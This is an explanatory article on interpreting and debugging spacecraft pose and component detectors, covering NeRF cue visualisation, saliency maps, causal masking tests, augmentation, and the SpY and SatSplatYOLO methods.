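*NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) presents a three-dimensional picture of the cues that a network needs, rather than a heat map for one image. The network studied was SPNv2, which Park and D'Amico developed to estimate the pose (position and orientation) of a known satellite, here Tango, the subject of the SPEED+ dataset.

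The method trains a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that represents a three-dimensional scene, to draw Tango well enough for SPNv2 to estimate its pose. To draw a pixel, the NeRF predicts the colour and density at points along a ray from the camera into the scene, then combines them. All the views come from the same scene, so a feature that helps from one angle also has to be consistent with the other views.

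Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a pose from the SPEED+ data and draw the satellite in that pose.
2. Give the drawing to SPNv2, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Compare SPNv2's output with the correct answer for the chosen pose.
4. Trace the error back through SPNv2 and adjust the generator to reduce it.

Legrand and colleagues averaged the corrections from ten drawings before each adjustment and made 1,000 adjustments, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In this training, they optimized the generator only to produce images from which SPNv2 could recover the correct pose, not to match photographs of Tango.

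The finished drawings consisted mainly of structural edges and asymmetrical parts, such as antennas, sun sensors and a torque rod (a magnetic device for controlling a satellite's orientation). SPNv2 was about as accurate on these drawings as on the original synthetic images, so these cues were enough for a good estimate. Meni and colleagues did not show this for the bright areas on their PEEK maps. SPNv2 may still use other cues when given a complete image.

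It makes sense that asymmetrical parts help, because a box-shaped body can look much the same from several sides, and an antenna on one side makes those views easier to distinguish. Parts far from the centre also move more as the satellite turns. A 1-degree rotation can move an antenna tip that is 1 metre from the centre by about 17 millimetres, but a point 20 centimetres from the centre by only 3.5 millimetres.

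Legrand and colleagues first trained another NeRF on 200 synthetic images of Tango, then reused its encoding of spatial positions in the generator. To check the effect, they also trained a generator without the reused encoding. That version needed 3,000 adjustments and recovered less detail, but the main cues were similar, so they did not simply come from the 200 images. Both versions could draw only the pixels covered by the satellite and left the rest black. This fixed Tango's outline in advance, which may have made its outer edges easier to recover.

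An earlier study, *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021), applied Grad-CAM to a pose network for the satellite Jason-1 and found that the heat was mostly on the satellite's central body. When the researchers explained only the network's estimate of the horizontal viewing angle, much of the heat moved to the solar panels in some views. The two studies used different networks and satellites, so the networks may have relied on different cues. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, which makes a thin antenna or an edge hard to pick out.

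Legrand and colleagues also examined how training affects the cues SPNv2 uses. The network learns several tasks at once. One output locates 11 points on the satellite (the eight corners of the body and the tips of three antennas), and another estimates the pose directly. The researchers trained a separate generator on the errors from each output. Both generators recovered mostly edges, but only the one trained on pose errors also drew two thin antennas on the satellite's sides. These antennas help determine the orientation but are not among the 11 points.

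They then trained a version of SPNv2 on pose estimation alone. The thin antennas disappeared from the generator's images, the three main antennas lost contrast, and traces of the synthetic solar panel texture appeared. On laboratory photographs taken under a harsh sunlamp, this version had an orientation error of 34.9 degrees and a position error of 38 centimetres, compared with 15.5 degrees and 28 centimetres for the version trained on several tasks.

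Legrand and colleagues concluded that the pose-only network had overfitted, learning details of the synthetic images that didn't carry over to real photographs. The solar panel texture is a plausible example, since a mock-up's surface differs from a rendered one. But the drawings don't show that the texture caused the extra error. The change in training may have affected the network in other ways, and comparing only one network of each kind can't rule out chance differences between training runs.

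The result matters for component detectors because the misleading texture was on the satellite itself. A heat map may be bright on a solar panel because the detector is responding to a pattern found only in renderings. Such a detector could miss a real panel with a different surface, even with nothing distracting in the background. Checking only whether the heat map highlights the satellite would not reveal this fault.

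The NeRF method couldn't have found the table or the Earth, because everything outside the satellite was black. It also relies on SPNv2 having been trained on a single satellite, whose shape the generator can gradually recover. The Florida detector learned from many designs, so there is no single shape to recover. An engineer could adapt the method by training a generator to draw one mock-up whose parts the detector labels correctly from every angle. To look for background cues, the generator would also have to draw the scene behind the mock-up.

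## Checking that a suspected cue causes the error

The PEEK map suggested that the laboratory table may have caused the false solar panel detection. To test this, an engineer has to change only the table and run the detector again. The Florida group's PEEK study reports no such test.

### Why a bright region is only a hypothesis

Strong activity on a PEEK map doesn't show that the detector used the object, because later layers may give that activity little weight. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) compared each filter's activity with its relevance, which is calculated by working backwards from the class score of one detection and dividing that score among the filters according to their contributions. They switched off filters one after another and recorded how much the class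 score changed. In YOLOv5, the effect was 2.39 when they started with the most relevant filters, using the best version of the relevance measure, and 1.46 when they started with the most active ones. A filter may be active because of another object in the picture, such as the rider when the detection is a horse.

The experiment ranked whole filters and PEEK ranks positions in the image, so the comparison with PEEK is only indirect.

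The person reading the map can also draw the wrong conclusion. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a bird classifier with deliberate faults, along with saliency maps and other explanations. One participant decided from a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at other species and took them as confirmation, without asking which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Some other participants also formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images and proposed corrections without checking it. Only two of the 18 asked how the saliency maps were computed.

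The maps were still useful, and about two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults, but they often overlooked classes that the classifier got right. For example, every training image of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the classifier could name the bird by recognising the plant. A satellite detector could likewise find a solar panel by relying on something else in the image and fail only when that cue is missing, so correct detections need testing too.

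Writing down the rival explanations and what each predicts before running any test helps protect against confirmation bias. The falsely detected panel was at the far right of the photograph, so the edge of the frame, rather than the table, could have caused the error.

| Possible cause | Cover the table | Move the table towards the centre | Add the table to the centre of a clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
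| The table alone | False panel disappears | False panel moves with it | New false panel appears |
| The edge of the frame alone | False panel stays | False panel stays at the edge | No new false panel |
| A table at the edge | False panel disappears | False panel disappears | No new false panel |

Covering the table can't distinguish the first cause from the last, which is why one test is rarely enough.

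### Five changes to make

The simplest change is to cover the suspected object or take it out of the room. If the false panel disappears, the object was necessary for that detection in that scene. If the false panel stays, the object may still have contributed. For example, if the table and the door frame behind it could each produce the false panel alone, it would disappear only when both were covered.

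Moving the object is a stronger test of a false detection than covering it. If the engineer moves the table a metre to the left and the false panel moves with it, a fixed feature of the room or camera probably isn't the cause. The table also stays visible, so a cover can't have caused the result.

The engineer can then insert the object into clean frames, where the detector previously drew no false panel. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a similar test to measure how much an image classifier depends on a cue. They add the cue to images that the classifier doesn't assign to the class associated with it. Their "spurious score" is the share of these images that switch to that class. They treat a score above 0.85 as proof of dependence and a score below 0.1 as its absence. For the satellite detector,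 new false panels in 34 of 40 clean frames would give a score of 0.85.

Replacing the background tests everything behind the satellite at once, including cues that no one has noticed. The engineer replaces the room with plain black, then with an image of the Earth. This test is especially useful when the detector misses an object. If the detector finds a missed antenna once the background is black, something in the room was interfering. Restoring half of the room at a time would then narrow down the source, unless the interference comes from two objects in different halves.

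The last change is to brightness only. Dimming the lamp is a different test from darkening the finished photograph, because a dimmer lamp also makes camera noise more noticeable. Brightening a photograph can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so a panel in deep shadow may need a second exposure.

Imaging conditions can matter more than the content of the scene. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, trained a classifier to recognise rooftop solar panels in Google aerial images, then tested it on the French mapping agency's images of the same installations at the same resolution. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.98 to 0.46, and the share of panels it missed rose from 1% to 68%. The score stayed at 0.98 on Google images from outside France.

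The two sets of images differed in camera, processing, weather and sometimes date, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of brightness. But it does show that a network can stop detecting panels when the scene has barely changed. Kasmi and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps of the missed panels highlighted no specific region, as we would expect if the cause affected the whole image.

### When the mask causes the change

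Digitally covering an object also adds a new shape to the image. A black rectangle has four straight edges, like a solar panel, and they can show against the laboratory's dark walls, which are not perfectly black. A mask over the table could therefore make the detector report a new false panel, or suppress the old one only because the detector has never seen such a patch.

The choice of mask can greatly change the result. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, combined saliency maps with image edits to study a Faster R-CNN detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They altered small patches in and just around each seal's box until the detector no longer detected the seal or they reached the edit limit.

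| Edit | Mean drop in confidence | Seals no longer detected |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform background colour | 0.97 | 97.3% |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 80.0% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21.3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' outlines and overall structure, which blurring largely preserves. That is plausible, but they also warn that such edits can make an image unlike the training data, so the edit itself may cause part of the drop. Testing with noise alone would have made the edited details seem far more important than testing with blur alone.

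The paper also reports a 100% success rate for black masks and ranks them above the other edits. That rate appears to count only the images where the mask worked, which were 40 out of 76 for Faster R-CNN. A test of the satellite detector should count every image the engineer tried.

The researchers didn't use edits to test the study's most interesting errors. The maps were bright on patches of black ice that the detector had mistaken for seals, one with a confidence of 0.58, but the researchers edited the seals and not the ice. Any good detector should stop detecting a seal that has been removed from the image, so these edits couldn't confirm why this one found seals that weren't there. Four other false detections were dark shapes at the edges of images, much like the laboratory table.

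Several controls help to separate the effect of removing a cue from the effect of the mask:

- Put the same mask over an equally large patch of bare wall. If the false panel disappears then too, the mask is affecting the detector in some other way.
- Repeat the test with different fills, such as the colour of the wall, a blur, and a texture copied from the surroundings. A real effect should survive most of them.
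- Check the detector's other boxes. If covering the table also lowers the confidence of an antenna on the far side of the image, the edit has had a wider effect.
- Record the confidence of rejected candidates as well as the final boxes. A fall from 0.26 to 0.24 would remove a box at a threshold of 0.25, although almost nothing had changed.

In a laboratory, the engineer can avoid many of these problems by covering the real table with black cloth. The light and camera noise then stay realistic, but the cloth adds folds and edges, so it needs the same bare-wall control.

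### A worked example with 27 views

An engineer might want to test the table under the conditions of the first Florida laboratory video. Neighbouring frames of that video were only 0.05 degrees apart, too similar to count as separate results.

The engineer instead takes one view every 10 degrees, from 0 to 260, which gives 27 views. At each position the mock-up stops, and the engineer photographs it once with the table visible and once with the table covered. These results are invented for illustration:

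| | False panel with table covered | No false panel with table covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False panel with table visible** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **No false panel with table visible** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | 8 | 19 | 27 |

McNemar's test is designed for pairs like these. It ignores the 11 views in which covering the table made no difference and looks at the 16 in which the result changed. If the cover had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 2 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is:

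(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0021

The three numbers in the brackets count the ways to get 0, 1 and 2 heads. Doubling the result to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004. A split this uneven would therefore be rare if covering the table made no difference.

The totals show the size of the effect, which the p-value doesn't measure. The false panel appeared in 20 of the 27 views (74%) with the table visible and in 8 (30%) with it covered. The table seems to matter a great deal, but it can't be the only cause. The edge of the frame might explain some of the remaining eight false panels, and the cloth might explain the two that appeared only when it was there. To check the cloth's effect, the engineer could take a third photograph at each position, with the cloth on bare wall and the table visible. If the false panel still appeared in about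 20 views, the engineer could be more confident that the cloth had no general effect.

If the engineer photographed one full turn with the table visible and then another with it covered, a lamp that dimmed as it warmed up would affect only the covered views. Tossing a coin at each position to decide whether to take the visible or the covered photograph first prevents this. It also keeps the test valid when neighbouring views resemble each other, because each toss is independent of the others.

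Rare errors need more views because, if only five views changed, the p-value would be 0.06 even if all five changed in the same direction. With six, it would be 0.03. Testing many objects creates the opposite problem, since one may appear to matter by chance. The PEEK maps highlighted five kinds of object in the room, including the table. A simple correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by five, giving 0.01, and the table's p-value would still be below that.

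The result would apply only to this detector, this table and this room. The engineer would have to try other flat, rectangular objects to learn whether the problem is more general.

### Experiments in which the cue was known

Researchers can test an explanation method more directly by training a detector to depend on a cue they have chosen. To test D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues placed a coloured dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO photographs, then trained YOLOv3 on the marked images.

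On ordinary photographs without dots, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected. These drops were small even though the detector had learned a false cue, so a small drop on unfamiliar images does not guarantee that a detector is free of such cues.

Moving the dot had much clearer effects. When the dot was well away from a hydrant, the detector could mistake the background beside the dot for another hydrant. Placing the dot inside the hydrant's box made the predicted box narrower, so the dot influenced both the class and the position. The D-RISE map for the false hydrant correctly highlighted the dot. In another case, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle, and the map highlighted the hydrant's bottle-like top instead.

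Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew about the dot before they looked at the maps, but they suggest that averaging the maps could have revealed it without that knowledge. When they aligned all the hydrant detections by their boxes and averaged their maps, a bright spot appeared at the top left corner. An engineer could adapt this for a fixed laboratory camera by averaging the maps without aligning them. Fixtures such as the table would stay sharp, while the turning satellite would blur.

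Hogan added a control model to this kind of experiment. One detector was trained on street images with a marker placed on the cars, and the control was trained without the markers. Hogan then compared both detectors' SHAP maps for a marked car. The control matters because the marker is conspicuous. If both maps are bright on the marker, that isn't evidence that the detector trained with markers learned to depend on it.

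The same design would test PEEK directly. The Florida group could train two satellite detectors, one of them on images with a small tag beside every solar panel, then insert the tag into clean frames to confirm that only that detector depends on it. If the PEEK maps were equally bright on the tag for both detectors, they would show that the tag was visible but not whether a detector used it. The training set is small, so the experiment would take fairly little compute.

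Planted cues are easier to find than most natural ones because they are distinct and appear with every object of the class. Dreyer and colleagues studied cues that detectors had picked up from ordinary photographs. They treat each filter as a "concept", such as the texture of a dog's fur, and trace its relevance back to the pixels. A filter's context score is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box:

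C = positive relevance outside the box / all positive relevance

If a filter has 30 units of relevance inside the box and 10 outside, its score for that image is 10/40, or 0.25. The average score over many images shows how much the detector uses that filter for the surroundings of a class.

To check the scores, they altered the backgrounds of 60 detections in eight ways, using noise, grey and random colours at full or half strength, and measured how much each filter's relevance changed. In YOLOv5, the correlation between context score and measured sensitivity was 0.80, and still fairly high at 0.71 when they calculated the scores from activity instead. But across the models, the activity-based scores were typically off by 0.40, compared with 0.17 for the relevance-based scores, because they overstated how much the models used the background. For example, a filter for giraffe skin was active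 on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box in question. By the same reasoning, a PEEK map could make a detector look more dependent on the Earth or the room than it is.

The researchers also found that YOLOv6 was using features of dogs to detect frisbees. When they painted a dog out of one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog filters lowered the frisbee score by about 6% on average when a dog was present and hardly changed it when there was none. Because the average drop was small, the missed frisbee may be an extreme case, or painting out the dog may have disturbed the detector in other ways.

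Such cues can come from objects that often appear together in the training data. In one dataset, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off filters for people reduced surfboard scores more than switching off filters for surfboards reduced person scores. Satellite components have a similar imbalance, because an antenna almost always appears next to a body, while many bodies have no visible antenna. A detector might therefore use the body to find the antenna. This would usually help, but if hard shadow hid the body, the detector could miss the antenna too, even if the antenna was well lit. An engineer could test this by darkening only the body.

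### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers either knew the cue or had found a good candidate. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know what cue to look for. They trained some classifiers to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others that ignored all three. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds.

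When an image contained the tag, saliency maps did highlight it for the classifiers that relied on it. Unfortunately, they also highlighted it for classifiers that didn't. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. These are the results for a simple gradient method:

| Task | Classifier relied on the tag | Classifier ignored the tag |
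|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag slightly more clearly when the classifier was not using it than when it was. An engineer who saw only those maps would have blamed the tag in both cases. Blaming every vent and door frame that is bright on a PEEK map is the same kind of mistake.

The opposite mistake occurs when the images contain no tag, so the maps have nothing suspicious to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of classifier on such images and concluded that the methods couldn't reliably reveal an unknown cue. Their figures don't fully support this, because the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they describe as weak, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has one detector and no sound version to compare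 it with, and two networks trained separately may also produce different maps by chance.

The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect, and the methods did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there. Many plausible cues for satellite detectors also lack a clear outline. Renderings may have smoother shading or less camera noise than photographs, and a detector could depend on either without any one part of the explanation map looking wrong.

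The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a false cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with saliency maps from SmoothGrad. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Telling participants about possible false cues did not change the SmoothGrad median.

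Only the combination of a warning and TCAV led participants to rejection, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a named concept, such as "hospital tag", influences a class. It can test a suspicion very directly, but someone has to name the concept first.

There is some disagreement about how general this result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) states in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare types of explanation on that task. Both studies are about explanation methods in general, and neither tested PEEK or a satellite detector.

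### What a set of maps can establish about unseen failures

Each saliency map describes one image, and a person has to interpret it. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* that this makes it very hard to build a full picture of how a complex model can fail. Their example is a well-known horse classifier that relied on a source tag in some photographs and on poles in others. It could therefore miss a horse when the tag was absent, or report one when there were only poles. Saliency maps for only the tagged photographs would have revealed the reliance on tags but not the reliance on poles.

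The number of maps an engineer examines limits which cues they can rule out. Suppose a cue affects 10% of images, and an engineer examines maps of 30 images chosen at random. The chance that none of the 30 is affected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so finding nothing is fairly good evidence against a cue that common. For a cue that affects 1% of images, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so finding nothing is very little evidence against it.

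This calculation assumes that the engineer recognises the cue whenever it is present. If the maps show it in only half of those images, the chance of overlooking the more common cue rises from 4% to 21%. The calculation also assumes that the 30 images are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

More maps would help with rare cues that appear in the test images, but not with conditions the test never included. The laboratory photographs could show how the detector responds to a table because a table was in the room. The engineer can find out whether the chaser's own robotic arm would also produce a false solar panel only by putting an arm in front of the camera.

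## Correcting the detector and testing the correction

Once a causal check has shown why the detector fails, the engineer can choose a remedy for that cause. Meni and colleagues hoped PEEK would help them improve their data in this way, but they do not report correcting the detector or testing it again.

| Confirmed cause | Most direct remedy | What the retest should show |
|---|---|---|
| An object found only in the test room | Cover or remove it | No more false detections at that spot |
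| A misleading background | Train on the same satellites in front of many backgrounds | The same boxes whatever the background |
| An unfamiliar design or unfamiliar lighting | Add designs and lighting to the training images | Higher recall for that component, even on designs left out of training |
| Confusion between two classes | Add examples that separate them, or allow the label "unknown" | Fewer wrong labels without more missed components |

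A recall figure alone can suggest the wrong correction, such as adding panel designs when the detector is mislabelling panels it has already located. The Florida detector found only 19.1% of the ten-sided solar panels. In one of the *SpY* experiments, Mahendrakar and colleagues kept the boxes from YOLOv5 and changed only how the system labelled them, and recall on those panels rose to 59.6%. Many of the boxes had probably been in the right place with the wrong label, so the problem with those panels was largely classification. However, the new labelling also reduced recall for antennas from 15.7% to 1.9%.

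### Cleaning the room and widening the training images

Covering the laboratory table corrects the test without changing the detector. This is the right remedy if the engineer wants to know how well the detector finds satellite parts. A green screen removes the whole room, but shiny foil can reflect the green, and replacing green pixels with black could then erase parts of the satellite from the image. A set of photographs with the clutter visible is still useful for testing for false detections.

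If the background misleads the detector in ways that could recur in orbit, the engineer has to change the training images. The engineer can cut each satellite out of its picture and paste it onto many other backgrounds. This requires an outline of the satellite, and Welsh and colleagues have already added outlines of all four component types to the Web Satellite Dataset. Some of the new backgrounds should contain unlabelled rectangles, so that training penalises the detector for calling them panels.

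Ulmer, Klüpfel and colleagues (2024), in *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap*, measured how much such alterations help. They trained more than 400 detectors on synthetic images of the satellite Tango, each with a different mix of 31 alterations, and tested them on the SPEED+ laboratory photographs. The task was to draw one box around the whole satellite. With no alterations, Mask R-CNN and a small Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 0, and YOLOv7 scored about 0.15. With the best mixes they reached 0.881, 0.750 and 0.932. (These scores average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are stricter than mAP@0.5.)

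Replacing the background was among the most influential alterations for the small Faster R-CNN, but results were mixed across the three networks. Ulmer and colleagues still recommend it because it enlarges the training set without destroying information about the satellite. Covering parts of the image with black rectangles, as the Florida group did, was among the least influential. Two alterations designed for space mattered a good deal for YOLOv7. One adds a white glare to the brightest part of the satellite, and the other darkens its dark regions without changing the bright ones. The darkening imitates the uneven light that may have hidden the body in the Florida photograph, so it would be sensible to try it there first.

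No network came close to its best score with fewer than ten alterations active, but scores fell again when too many were active, probably because the images had lost too much information. The search chose its mixes by their scores on the laboratory photographs, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic. The best mix for the soft light boxes was never the best for the harsh sunlamp, which suggests that the search partly fitted the lighting it was tested on.

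None of these alterations creates a new antenna or panel shape, so the engineer also needs more satellites in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations*, a 2026 review, recommends varying the target's dimensions, its surface materials and the direction of the sun when generating images, while keeping the results physically consistent. *Bridging the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Spacecraft Recognition* (2025) reports that adding laboratory photographs to synthetic training data substantially improved results on real images, especially when the researchers selected a representative subset to limit overfitting. If the detector is meant for unknown satellites, those photographs have to show a different mock-up from the one in the test.

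Adapting the network only once the chaser can see its target is less practical. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) points out that such methods need images of the target and more computing power than current space-grade hardware has.

### SpY: shapes first, then written rules

The Florida group tried to remedy class confusion by writing down how people recognise satellite parts. For SpaceYOLO, the first version, Mahendrakar and colleagues showed 24 aerospace engineering students pictures of Landsat, Envisat, Anik and the Mir space station and asked them to name the components and give their reasons. The students relied mainly on shape, then texture, then a part's position on the spacecraft.

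SpaceYOLO identified satellite parts by shape and texture. Its shape detector learned circles and rectangles from only 53 images, made from 30 simple drawings, and a second step classified each shape by how much its brightness varied. It was a proof of concept and mostly did worse than YOLOv5. In the best-lit of three laboratory tests, it found 8 of 15 antennas while YOLOv5 found 7, but it found only 1 of 30 bodies while YOLOv5 found 14.

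SpY, the second version, has a much better shape detector. Mahendrakar and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 network on computer-generated circles, rectangles, triangles and rings in shades of grey, and it scored an mAP@0.5 of 0.947 on similar shapes. They also changed the training objective to reward boxes that together cover all the labelled parts, because a later step can discard a box but can't recover a missing one.

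That later step gives every box a set of scores for each class:

- The shape score, s, is 2 for the classes that a shape suggests most strongly and 1 for the rest. A triangle gives 2 to thruster, and a circle gives 2 to antenna.
- The colour score, c, depends on the share of the box's pixels in certain colours, such as blue for solar panels and silver or grey for bodies.
- Two texture scores, v and e, compare the variance and entropy of the pixel brightness with those of labelled components.

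SpY combines them in two ways, one by adding colour and texture and one by multiplying them:

additive score = s × (c + v + e)

multiplicative score = s × (v + e) × c

A fixed list of rules then determines the class of each box. For instance, if blue has the highest colour score, the rules usually label the box a solar panel, whatever its shape. Otherwise, if thruster has the highest additive score, they label it a thruster.

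The example below uses invented colour and texture scores for an engine nozzle. The nozzle looks like a triangle from the side and a circle from behind.

| Class | c | v + e | Additive score as a triangle | Additive score as a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Body | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Solar panel | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Thruster | 0.30 | 1.05 | 2.70 | 1.35 |

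SpY would label the nozzle a thruster from the side and an antenna from behind, even though its colour and texture are the same in both views. A major advantage of written rules is that an engineer can see exactly why this happens. Explaining the same error in YOLOv5 would take a saliency map and several experiments.

SpY can also label a part "unknown", which Mahendrakar and colleagues describe as a safety feature for parts it can't classify with confidence. Under the published formulas, however, the label applies only to boxes that are mostly dark. The unknown class has no texture scores, so its additive score is just the share of black pixels in the box, and SpY chooses it only if that share is above 0.5 and higher than the scores of all four components. A well-lit part that scores almost equally as an antenna and as a thruster is still labeled as one of the two. Labeling a part "unknown"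 whenever its top two scores were close would better match the stated purpose.

### What SpY gained

Mahendrakar and colleagues tested YOLOv5, SpY and a combination of the two on the 12 sets of laboratory images. The combination takes body detections only from YOLOv5. When a box from YOLOv5 and a box from SpY overlap by more than half their combined area (IoU above 0.5), it averages them, and it keeps all the other boxes.

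| | YOLOv5 | SpY | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all components | 0.362 | 0.210 | 0.436 |
| F1 | 0.315 | 0.167 | 0.304 |
| mAP@0.5 | 0.361 | 0.131 | 0.280 |
| Antenna recall | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.215 |
| Body recall | 0.555 | 0.198 | 0.577 |
| Solar panel recall | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.491 |
| Thruster recall | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.056 |

SpY alone was worse than YOLOv5, but it found some parts that YOLOv5 missed, so the two together had the highest recall. Recall rose from 0.362 to 0.436, a gain of 20.4%. The paper's abstract gives 23.4%, which matches the gain in the plain average of the four component recalls, from 0.2713 to 0.3348. The gain is six or seven percentage points, depending on the average, and the combination still missed about 94% of the thrusters.

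Some gain in recall was almost guaranteed, because adding a second set of boxes rarely removes a correct one. But it also adds false boxes. If the F1 scores were calculated from the overall precision and recall, precision fell from about 0.28 to 0.23. It would be fairer to lower YOLOv5's confidence threshold until it drew as many boxes as the combination, and then compare recall. The drop in mAP from 0.361 to 0.280 gives reason to suspect that YOLOv5 alone might do just as well.

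SpY also responded to the background, despite its written rules. Its shape detector picked up the rails of the gantry that moves the camera, creases in the black curtains and the small markers of the laboratory's motion-tracking system. It made 1.32 times as many detections as YOLOv5 inside the labelled parts of the images and 2.69 times as many outside them. This follows from the design, since training a network to find any rectangle doesn't teach it to ignore rails. The rules applied afterwards use only the contents of each box, so they can't reject a grey rectangle for being several metres behind the satellite.

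SpY has an optional step that should help with this. It filters out the background, traces the satellite's outline and crops the image around it. The search for the best settings selected a configuration with cropping switched off, but that doesn't show that the background was harmless, because a rectangular crop still includes whatever lies between the panels and the frame, and it changes the apparent size of every part. Mahendrakar and colleagues also made sure that the crop never cut into a hand-drawn box in the laboratory images, which would be impossible to check for an unknown satellite in orbit.

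The choice of settings is a larger problem. To tune the rule-based classifier, the researchers tried 592 combinations on the 12 laboratory sets, selected mainly for the highest F1 score, and then reported results on the same 12 sets. They chose the shape detector's settings in a separate search on those sets. With so many combinations tried, the best one probably scored well partly because it fit quirks of that mock-up and that room.

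The rules also encode knowledge of the mock-up. Its solar panels are acrylic sheets painted blue, the colour that SpY assigns to panels. Their backs are white, so the researchers adjusted the colour score to count a mostly white box as a panel. On a real satellite, this could make SpY misclassify a white radiator as a panel. The texture scores come from labelled laboratory photographs containing 966 bodies, or about 80 for each of the 12 sets. That is close to the 72 frames in a full turn, so these may well be the test photographs themselves.

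The group had first tried to take texture values for SpaceYOLO from web images, but these varied so erratically that they caused massive errors in the laboratory. Texture values measured in the laboratory may be just as useless in orbit. A test on a different mock-up would settle the question. Without one, the group could choose all the settings and texture scores using two of the three panel designs and test on the third, although the body, antenna and thruster would still be familiar.

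### SatSplatYOLO: a vote among rendered views

Some errors appear only from certain viewpoints. For example, the detector may draw a false antenna box on the satellite's body from one angle but not from another a few degrees away. SatSplatYOLO, by Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to remove such errors by combining detections from many nearby viewpoints through a vote.

The chaser first photographs the satellite from all sides, and the software builds a three-dimensional model by Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts their position, size and colour until the cloud reproduces the photographs. A computer can then quickly draw the scene from new viewpoints.

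For each of 84 photographs, Nguyen and colleagues drew 64 extra views from virtual cameras placed around the real one, and ran YOLOv5 on all of them. They then combined the results:

1. Boxes that overlap heavily across the views form a group.
2. Each group takes its most common class, and the share of its boxes with that class is its purity. Small groups and groups of low purity drop out.
3. If a group matches a box in the original photograph, that box takes the group's class, an averaged position, and the higher of its own confidence and the group's purity.
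4. A group with no matching box becomes a new detection, and an original box with no matching group disappears.

Bodies are exempt from the correction because YOLOv5 already found them almost perfectly in these photographs. In the paper's example, YOLOv5 drew a false antenna box over most of the body. That area was labelled "body" more often than "antenna" in the extra views, so the false box was outvoted.

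The researchers tried 12 arrangements of virtual cameras. The one that did best on the unknown satellite spread the cameras evenly over a sphere. These are its results compared with those of YOLOv5 on the original photographs.

| | Precision | Recall | mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known satellite, photographs only | 0.770 | 0.728 | 0.758 |
| Known satellite, with rendered views | 0.740 | 0.604 | 0.652 |
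| Unknown satellite, photographs only | 0.544 | 0.384 | 0.432 |
| Unknown satellite, with rendered views | 0.590 | 0.384 | 0.485 |

For the known satellite, which the detector had seen in training, all 12 arrangements lowered the mAP. A likely reason is that the drawn views are slightly blurred, so the detector's poorer results on them override its good results on real photographs.

For the unknown satellite, only three of the 12 arrangements beat the original mAP of 0.432, one of them by 0.001, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. The best arrangement did not change recall. Another raised recall to 0.460 but cut precision to 0.444. The researchers also tuned four thresholds separately for each case and tested on the same images, a weakness SpY shares.

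Voting works well when the views make different mistakes. Suppose each view has a 30% chance of labelling the body "antenna", independently of the others. The chance that at least half of 64 views do so is less than 1 in 1,000. If the chance in each view is 70%, the vote will almost always be wrong. The 64 views are also far from independent, since they show the same satellite from nearly the same direction, under the same lamp, through the same reconstruction. A hard shadow across a panel or an unfamiliar antenna design will appear in all of them.

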